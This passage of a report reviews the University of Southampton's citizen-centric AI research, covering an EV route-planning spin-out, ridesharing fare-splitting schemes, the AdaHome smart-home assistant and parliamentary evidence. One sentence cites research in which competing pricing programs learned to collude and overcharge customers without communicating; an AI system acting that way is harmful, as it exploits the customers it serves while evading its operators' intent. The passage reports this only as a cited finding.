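Shafipour and Stein founded a company, also called EVtonomy, to sell the idea. CCAIS's July blog post *EVtonomy* (2023) reports that they had joined the 2023 cohort of Future Worlds, the university's start-up accelerator, and travelled with it to San Francisco and Silicon Valley. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, helped them meet customers and business partners in Germany.

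EVtonomy does not seem to have been looking for investors at that point, at least publicly. Electronic Specifier's *Future Worlds to launch six new startups at London Tech Week* lists the six companies due to pitch at the accelerator's Demo Day in June 2023 and how much most of them wanted to raise, but EVtonomy is not on the list.

In September 2023 the app was "yet to be launched", according to *Evtonomy founder*, UKTN's introduction to an interview with Stein. It also said the app could show when a station was out of service and estimate waiting times. Eight months later the conference paper listed waiting times among future plans, so the article may have described the intended product, or the demonstration may have used a simpler version.

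The spin-out appears to have still existed in 2026, when CCAIS listed Shafipour among its former members as "CEO, EVtonomy". That job title is weak evidence that the company is trading, and a search found no launch announcement and no figures for users, revenue or investment.

### Splitting a taxi fare

Unlike planning a route for one driver, sharing a taxi requires a way to split the fare. In *Coalition Formation in Ridesharing with Walking Options*, Cipolina-Kun, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2022) studied riders who walk to a common pick-up point, share a car to a single drop-off point and walk the rest of the way. The researchers wanted riders who walk more to pay less.

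Their software first groups people with similar starts and destinations. Within each group, it tries every way of dividing the riders into cars of up to four. For each car, it places the pick-up and drop-off points to minimise the riders' total distance from them. It then adds the taxi fare and a price for the riders' walking. That price rises faster than the distance, because people mind the second half of a long walk more than the first. The software picks the division with the lowest total.

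It then splits each fare in inverse proportion to the riders' walking costs. If w_i is rider i's walking cost, that rider's share of the fare is (1/w_i) divided by the sum of 1/w_j over everyone in the car. For example, three people with walking costs of 1, 2 and 4 might share a £14 taxi. The inverses are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which sum to 1.75, so they pay £8, £4 and £2.

The rule gives odd results when one rider hardly walks. With walking costs of 0.1, 1 and 1, the first rider pays almost £12 of the £14. A rider could plausibly walk even less. If three riders live along one straight street, the meeting point that minimises their total walking is the middle rider's front door. If the same person is also in the middle at the other end, their walking cost is zero and the formula divides by zero. With only two riders, the software puts the meeting points halfway between them, so they split the fare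 equally.

Cipolina-Kun and colleagues tried the method on 30 simulated riders at random locations, who ended up in nine cars. Riders saved 63% on average compared with taking a taxi alone, and nobody was worse off. Most of that saving must come from sharing a car, so the result is little evidence that this way of splitting the fare is better than splitting it equally. The team checked that the payments cover the fare and looked at when riders gain from taking part, but did not check whether a rider could pay less by giving a false address. Riders also have to send their locations to a trusted central system. The team counts this as a privacy benefit because riders don't have to tell one another where they live, but it protects privacy much less than keeping the data on a private device would.

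Passengers book at different times, so a new request may arrive when a car is already carrying others. Protopapas, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2024) addressed this case in *Online Decentralised Mechanisms for Dynamic Ridesharing*. Each new rider gets quotes from several cars and picks one. The quote covers the extra driving and compensation for any passenger the detour delays.

In one example, a car is carrying one passenger when a second person asks for a ride. Driving costs £1 per unit of time, and each rider values a unit of their own time at £1. The car could serve them in three orders.

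| Order of stops | Extra driving | Compensation to first passenger | New rider pays | New rider's total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect new rider, drop new rider, drop first passenger | £8 | £8 | £16 | 11 |
| Collect new rider, drop first passenger, drop new rider | £6 | £2 | £8 | 13 |
| Drop first passenger, collect new rider, drop new rider | £8 | £0 | £8 | 15 |

The paper gives the first time as 10, but the distances on its map add up to 11. The middle option is best for the new rider. It is quicker than the last option and costs the same, while the first option saves two more units of time but costs £8 more. The first passenger arrives two units late and receives £2 in compensation.

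The team simulated between 100 and 1,000 riders on a grid of streets and compared this compensation scheme with a taxi scheme, which served riders singly in order of arrival, and a discount scheme, which took 10% or 20% off the fare for sharing. In time and money combined, riders were about 14% better off with compensation than with the taxi scheme in one experiment, and about 50% better off in another, where requests came more often and riders were less patient on average. The discount scheme looked best at the time of booking, but later passengers then caused delays for which riders received no compensation.

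The environmental results are weaker. The discount scheme needed the least driving in the first experiment, and the differences in the second were within the margin of error. Reducing traffic is one of the main arguments for sharing cars, but the simulations don't show that compensation reduces it, even compared with a service that carries passengers one at a time.

The scheme discourages lying only among riders who ignore what might happen after they book. For example, if two neighbours are going to the same station a minute apart, the first to book pays for the car, and the second, who causes no detour or delay, rides free. If they know about each other, each would rather book second. Protopapas and colleagues give a similar example and suspect that under these conditions only schemes like the plain taxi queue can be fully truthful.

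### Incentives that change with conditions

In *Adaptive Incentive Engineering in Citizen-Centric AI*, presented at the same conference in May 2024, Koohy, Buermann and colleagues (2024) asked why such schemes are so rarely used in practice. Their co-authors include Stein and someone from Zaptec, which makes electric car chargers. They define adaptive incentives as rewards that a system keeps adjusting in response to feedback and changing circumstances. The rewards can be money, recognition or social benefits. Like the 2023 paper, this one sets out an agenda and contains no experiment.

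It names four research challenges, one of which is the changing and uncertain environment. Supply varies, the weather affects demand, and people may give false information about what they need. An incentive that usually works can do harm in unusual conditions. The paper gives the example of a ride-sharing service whose fares rise sharply during a natural disaster.

Social acceptance is also a challenge. The 2023 design recommended tailoring incentives to the individual, but customers may see this as personalised pricing. If two people share a taxi and one pays more, that person will want to know why. Koohy and colleagues mention that Amazon's attempt to charge customers different prices backfired. They also cite research in which competing pricing programs learned to collude without communicating, so a company could overcharge people without anyone having planned it.

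They are most critical of theory, including that of their own field. In the second-price auction for a charging slot, described earlier, bidding honestly is the best strategy, but this achieves little if bidders don't understand it and try to outsmart the auction. They cite a 2018 experiment on people misstating their preferences in the system that places trainee doctors in hospitals. They also object to judging a scheme by whether payments cover costs and whether each participant gains, because companies plan years ahead and customers can go to a competitor. These criticisms are fair, and they apply to the ridesharing papers above. Both papers check that payments cover costs, and the 2022 paper also examines when each rider gains from taking part. Stein, Yazdanpanah and Enrico Gerding are co-authors of all three papers.

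Koohy and colleagues give the least attention to the remaining challenge, evaluation. They want researchers to measure real-world outcomes and what users and companies need, but they don't propose a test or a benchmark. Evaluation seems the most urgent of the four challenges for CCAIS, because its ridesharing schemes had been tested only on simulated riders and its route planner had no published trial.

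### Which of the promised applications appeared

In 2020 the University of Southampton said that the fellowship would "develop and trial" AI systems in a range of areas. The most visible results, EVtonomy and the ridesharing research, are in mobility, but they differ somewhat from those announced. The planned work with EA Technology and Energy Systems Catapult was on smart charging that takes drivers' incentives into account, whereas EVtonomy selects where to stop and offers no incentives. Neither ridesharing paper has an author from Siemens Mobility, Thales or Connected Places Catapult, the partners for on-demand transport.

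Research on home energy also led to published work, including a paper by Deshmukh and colleagues on households that disagree about energy use. CCAIS lists projects on a smart-home assistant and on comfort and energy use in buildings. Much of this work came after 2024.

A search found no published work or trial from the fellowship on disaster response, even though CCAIS still names it as an application area and Stein had worked on it before the award. The same goes for advice and medical support during epidemics, and for policing and national security. The group's project titles don't mention disasters or epidemics either. Some work for Dstl or Thales could be confidential, which might explain the gap in security research, but this is less convincing for epidemics, where the aim was to advise the public.

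## Language models, public workshops and policy advice from 2024 to 2026

When drivers registered with EVtonomy, they had to say how much they cared about time and cost. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce ordinary language, can instead let people tell an agent what they want in their own words. By November 2026, at least four of the seventeen projects on the CCAIS website used such models. One project simulates the occupants of a building to help predict its energy use, and another helps people work with groups of robots.

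### The 2024 framework

Zhaoxing Li, Stein and Yazdanpanah argued for this change in a 2024 paper. According to CCAIS's *Towards Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems Based on Large Language Models* (2025), they saw language models as a "pivotal technology" for citizen-centric systems. They expected the models to make agents easier for non-experts to use, carry feedback in both directions, and let people take part while a system is running. The 2023 design already had these aims, so language models changed the group's methods more than its goals.

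The paper also lists four problems: modelling each citizen accurately, protecting citizens' interests, improving security and explaining what the system does. The first is serious because an agent's language can be fluent even when its model of its owner is wrong. The agents in Fell's study of household energy made this kind of mistake about car charging.

Like the 2022 workshop's list, this one leaves out people who misstate their needs. A language model can make it easier for people to tell an agent what they need, but it does not prevent them from exaggerating.

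Li, Stein and Yazdanpanah used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as their example of what language models could do. Newer models have since overtaken it, so that part of the paper is now mainly of historical interest. But GPT-4 ran on remote servers, which was hard to reconcile with CCAIS's promise to keep personal data on private devices. The group's later work on smart homes deals with this problem directly.

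Interest in language models also spread well beyond the three authors. Schneiders and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on the same theme whose 21 authors include Stein and most of his researchers and PhD students.

### CAIR and AdaHome

CAIR is a smart-home assistant that the group described on its website in August 2025. The name stands for Citizen-Centric AI for Resilient IoT Systems, where IoT means the "internet of things", or everyday devices with a network connection. According to CCAIS's *Citizen-Centric AI for Resilient IoT Systems (CAIR)*, the assistant runs entirely on a device in the home and works as follows:

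1. The user says a wake word, such as "Blueberry", and then a request, such as "make the room comfortable".
2. The assistant checks a local store of the user's routines and settings.
3. If nothing there matches, a small language model works out what the user probably wants. It writes a plan in JSON, a strict text format that other software can read reliably.
4. Another program turns the plan into commands for the devices.
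5. If the user says "No, warmer", the assistant changes or reverses the action and records the correction. A very small model then looks for new preferences in what the user said.

CCAIS gives no test results for CAIR, but in *AdaHome*, Lim, Li and Stein (2026) tested an assistant with very similar aims. Li and Stein also worked on CAIR, but the results below are for AdaHome only.

AdaHome first sorts requests into three types. "Turn on bedroom light" is direct, "the room is too hot" is indirect, and "I want to relax" is ambiguous because the right response depends on the person. The language model writes the commands for direct requests immediately, but for the others it first writes a short note on what the user means, for example that arriving guests will need light and heating. If the request is ambiguous, the assistant asks the user to confirm its plan.

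The team tested AdaHome on 90 typed requests, 30 of each kind, in a simulated home with 12 devices. They compared it with their own versions of three earlier assistants, Sasha, SAGE and Harmony. All four used the same small model, Llama 3.2-3B, on a computer costing about £200 to £300.

| Assistant | Success on direct requests | Success on indirect requests | Success on ambiguous requests | Average time for a direct request |
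|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaHome | 86.7% | 86.7% | 88.9% | 10.5 seconds |
| Sasha | 56.7% | 63.3% | 30.0% | 15.1 seconds |
| SAGE | 63.3% | 67.8% | 84.4% | 18.0 seconds |
| Harmony | 41.1% | 65.6% | 92.2% | 28.8 seconds |

Harmony's lead on ambiguous requests is one request in thirty. On direct requests, it often switched on devices that nobody had mentioned. Lim and colleagues conclude that long chains of reasoning can make a small model worse at simple tasks. That seems right for these versions, but the comparison gives little evidence of how the rival designs would perform with a larger model.

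A second language model judged the answers to indirect and ambiguous requests. Its judgments closely matched those of research team members on a sample of 48 answers. It could judge only whether AdaHome's response was reasonable, not whether it fit a particular user's idea of relaxing, because the test involved no actual user.

AdaHome is also still slower and less reliable than a light switch. It took over ten seconds to carry out direct requests and got about one in eight of them wrong.

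AdaHome identified the type of request correctly only 75.6% of the time. Lim and colleagues say these errors mostly add time rather than reduce accuracy. However, the request type also determines whether AdaHome asks for confirmation, which they describe as a safeguard for actions such as unlocking a door. If AdaHome mistook an ambiguous request for an indirect one, it would not ask for confirmation.

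### How AdaHome learns a habit

AdaHome learns from the plans that users confirm or correct. It reduces each request to a short phrase, so that "movie night" and "let's watch a movie" count as nearly the same, and finds up to ten similar requests from the past. Each of these gets a weight:

w = S³ × e^(−0.1t)

S measures how similar the two requests are in meaning (1 if identical), and t is the number of days since the earlier request. The weight halves about every seven days. The estimated probability that the user wants a device on is the total weight of the occasions when it was on, divided by the total weight of all occasions.

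The team used 30 invented sequences of eight requests to compare AdaHome with a common alternative that retrieves past choices and adds them to the model's instructions. AdaHome repeated a steady preference 87.5% of the time, against 52.5% for the alternative. After a one-off exception, it returned to the old preference in 80% of cases, against 10%. It adopted every lasting change, while the alternative adopted 30%, though AdaHome took slightly longer (2.6 requests on average, against 2.0).

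These differences are large, but they may depend on how often people make a request. Suppose someone had the lamp off for three film nights and on for the fourth. The table shows what AdaHome's formula predicts for the next film night if all the requests mean the same thing.

| Film nights | Weight of the latest night (lamp on) | Total weight of the three earlier nights (lamp off) | Probability of "on" |
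|---|---|---|---|
| Every evening | 0.90 | 2.23 | 29% |
| Once a week | 0.50 | 0.43 | 54% |

If the lamp comes on above 50%, a single exception leaves the daily viewer's habit in place but overturns the weekly viewer's. A longer history would not help the weekly viewer, because the weights shrink so fast that the latest night always outweighs all the earlier ones combined. Lim and colleagues chose the rate of decay to suit weekly patterns in the home, but it makes weekly habits the easiest to overturn.

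The memory also handles only "on" and "off". It can't learn a preferred temperature, so it couldn't learn from "No, warmer", CAIR's own example of a correction. Lim and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say the system needs long-term studies with users.

AdaHome comes much closer to the 2020 plan on privacy than EVtonomy did, because its language model and record of preferences both stay on a computer in the home. It is a personal agent in a narrow sense, since it controls its owner's devices but doesn't negotiate with an energy company or other people's agents.

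### When a wish conflicts with a principle

An agent that learns habits may still act against its owner's values. Deshmukh and colleagues proposed a layer of software on top of an existing AI system that checks its decisions against the ethical views of the people it affects. Their 2024 paper divides the research into four areas:

- **Representation:** expressing ethical principles in a form that software can use.
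- **Elicitation:** finding out which principles each person holds.
- **Aggregation:** combining the principles of everyone affected.
- **Alignment:** making sure that the system's behaviour fits the combined result.

In an invented example, Priya, who lives with her elderly father, has told their energy agent to put renewable power first. On a still January evening, when the grid has little wind power, she asks for the whole house to be heated to 23°C.

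The agent first needs a precise version of her principle, such as "don't heat above 19°C when most electricity comes from fossil fuels". It then has to decide whether she really holds it, and might ask her, because Deshmukh and colleagues warn that people may give the answer they think is right instead of their real view. Her father puts comfort first, and a combined rule might allow 21°C in his room and 19°C elsewhere. Deshmukh and colleagues expect such a rule to be a new ethical position that belongs to the group and may not match any member's. The agent would reject the plan to heat the whole house and suggest the compromise.

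If no option is ethically acceptable, the agent should say so and, if possible, put the system into a safe state. In this house, that could mean keeping every room at 18°C until Priya and her father decide.

The hardest part is telling whether Priya has changed her mind or is just cold tonight. Deshmukh and colleagues want systems to detect when people's ethics change, but they offer no test for this. Learning from behaviour, as AdaHome does, could make the problem worse. If Priya gave in to the cold every evening, the agent would learn to ignore her principle, even if she still believed in it and wanted help living by it.

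### The game that won the 2025 award

The group next developed a computer game to find out people's ethical preferences. The game, not CAIR, won the Best Demo Award at AAMAS 2025, a large conference on autonomous agents held in Detroit in May (AIhub, *Congratulations to the #AAMAS2025 best paper, best demo, and distinguished dissertation award*, 2025).

Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Serious Games for Ethical Preference Elicitation*, put the player in charge of a drone that puts out fires in a city. The player faces three kinds of dilemma, each meant to test for one ethical outlook:

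- Two buildings are on fire, one with many people inside and the other with few. This tests for utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total benefit.
- People need rescuing from a place that could damage the drone, such as a fireworks store. This tests for the virtue of bravery.
- The fire is in a restricted area, such as an airport. This tests for deontology, the ethics of rules and duties.

At the end, the player sees how closely their choices matched each outlook. The designers hope the game will be more accurate than a questionnaire, because people often don't know their own ethical preferences or can't put them into words.

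That is plausible, but the dilemmas may not separate the three outlooks very well. Most people would save the larger group, whatever their ethical theory. The second dilemma hardly measures bravery, because the player is in no danger and a utilitarian would also risk a drone to save lives. Only the restricted-area dilemma clearly sets a rule against saving people.

The designers had not validated the game with real users when they published the paper, but they planned to compare it with questionnaires. The award therefore recognises a demonstration and is not evidence that the game measures ethics correctly. The game is set in a disaster, but it is designed to study players' values and is not the disaster-response system the university promised in 2020.

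### Three workshops and fourteen imagined agents

The group also asked people what they wanted from AI agents. Schneiders and colleagues describe three workshops. The first two, with 8 and 6 participants, were for members of the public, including students, priests, journalists, retired people and legal experts. Most participants (43 of 57) attended the third, which brought together government officials, AI specialists, companies and charities.

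In the first two workshops, participants completed a story that began with an AI agent having done something extraordinary or awful overnight. They then built models of a total of 14 imagined agents, using Lego, Play-Doh, magazine cuttings and office supplies, and described how these agents might help or harm a community.

At the third workshop, five groups each received two or three of these models and a workbook based on the earlier sessions. They placed each agent on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 to show when they thought it could be in use. They also discussed whether it would work in practice, how to improve it, and what money, infrastructure or other support it would need from government and industry.

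Schneiders and colleagues do not report where the groups placed the agents. Some of the discussion appears in CCAIS's *Citizen-Centric Artificial Intelligence Systems Workshop 2025* (2025), an account of an event on 30 January 2025 that was almost certainly the third workshop. Participants worried more about the infrastructure around flying agents than about the agents themselves. They asked who would decide what counts as a fact for fact-checking agents, and who would be at fault if an agent hurt someone. So the obstacles were often political or legal ones that better technology alone would not remove.

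Schneiders and colleagues date all three workshops to 2025, but the January event used models from earlier workshops. The first two must have taken place in 2024, unless they were held in the four weeks before the January event.

Schneiders and colleagues draw three lessons. The first is that meaningful engagement is difficult, because organisers must recruit a varied group, show participants what became of their ideas and give them some benefit beyond a shopping voucher. The team also warns about "participation washing" in consultation generally, though nobody appears to have accused these workshops of it. Their answer is to involve people from the first idea to a possible working system.

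By that standard, the team's own workshops fell short, because each one had new participants. The team says this let more people contribute, but admits that the people who made the models might have benefited from hearing the experts discuss them. In future, it wants the same people to take part throughout.

The second lesson is that people at the workshops had different ideas of what "agent" and "artificial intelligence" mean. The researchers therefore began the public sessions with a short introduction to AI and its good and bad effects. They recognise that this may have steered participants towards the researchers' views, and say that researchers should be aware of their biases. A more practical safeguard would be to collect some of the stories before giving the introduction.

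The third lesson is that turning imagined agents into working systems is hard. The team suggests feasibility studies, prototypes and further rounds of feedback for each idea, but reports none of these for the 14 agents. For AdaHome, which came out later, Lim and colleagues started from the technical weaknesses of earlier smart-home assistants rather than from the models.

### Advice to Parliament

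In May 2024 the group sent evidence to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which was examining the use of AI in government. In *Written evidence submitted by The Citizen-Centric AI Systems Team*, Kiden, Yazdanpanah and Stein proposed a framework called Responsible Use of Citizen-Centric AI (RECA). Its four principles are the requirements of the 2023 design under slightly different names. Departments could use them to assess AI products they buy or to guide the systems they help to build.

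Kiden and colleagues recommended five steps:

- Build the principles into government policy and procurement, with impact assessments for all AI projects that the government supports.
- Create rules for audits, certification and compensation.
- Develop technical standards with professional bodies.
- Train officials and developers.
- Involve citizens and other affected groups in decisions.

The advice is sensible but broad. It leaves out which step should come first, what the steps would cost and how badly a system would have to fail before a department should reject it. Kiden and colleagues also suggest that government websites could analyse users' behaviour to personalise services, with technical protections for privacy. This does not fit well with the group's original plan, because the state would be learning people's preferences instead of an agent working for the citizen.

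In September 2025, Kiden, Yazdanpanah and colleagues made a second, more specific submission, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on behalf of CCAIS and Responsible AI UK. They urged caution about a government plan to estimate asylum seekers' ages from their faces. They argued that trauma and malnutrition can make children look older, so the software might classify some children as adults. They cited research on how trauma speeds up ageing, but no test of the software on young asylum seekers, so the size of the risk is unknown.

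They also criticised the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, a strategy for expanding the use of AI. In their view, it contains too little about consent when researchers reuse public data, presents copyright as an obstacle to innovation, and provides no way for people to challenge decisions made by AI. They recommended stricter rules for fields such as healthcare and aviation, and wanted discussions about regulation to begin during a system's design.

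On liability, they give the example of a national software update that causes harm. The developer may seem responsible at first, but one user's settings may turn out to have triggered the failure. This matters especially for citizen-centric AI because CCAIS wants people to adjust how their systems behave, and giving users more control could also mean giving them more of the blame when something goes wrong.

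Kiden then gave evidence in person to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 29 October 2025. According to the uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), she said that the UK relies on separate regulators for each sector but they lack the skills to regulate AI. She doubted that the UK could simply copy another country, and quoted an American professor's view that it is sometimes "good to be second". Another witness, the doctor and broadcaster Kevin Fong, wanted the UK to explore the question urgently, and the committee's chair took this to mean that being second might not be an option.

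Kiden ended with four recommendations, according to CCAIS (2026): consider both the abilities and the risks of AI, decide in advance what counts as success and what happens after a failure, bring technologists and policymakers closer together, and spend more on public engagement and AI education. CCAIS says that the committee invited her because of the written submission. This does not show that the government adopted any of the group's advice, and CCAIS does not claim that it did.
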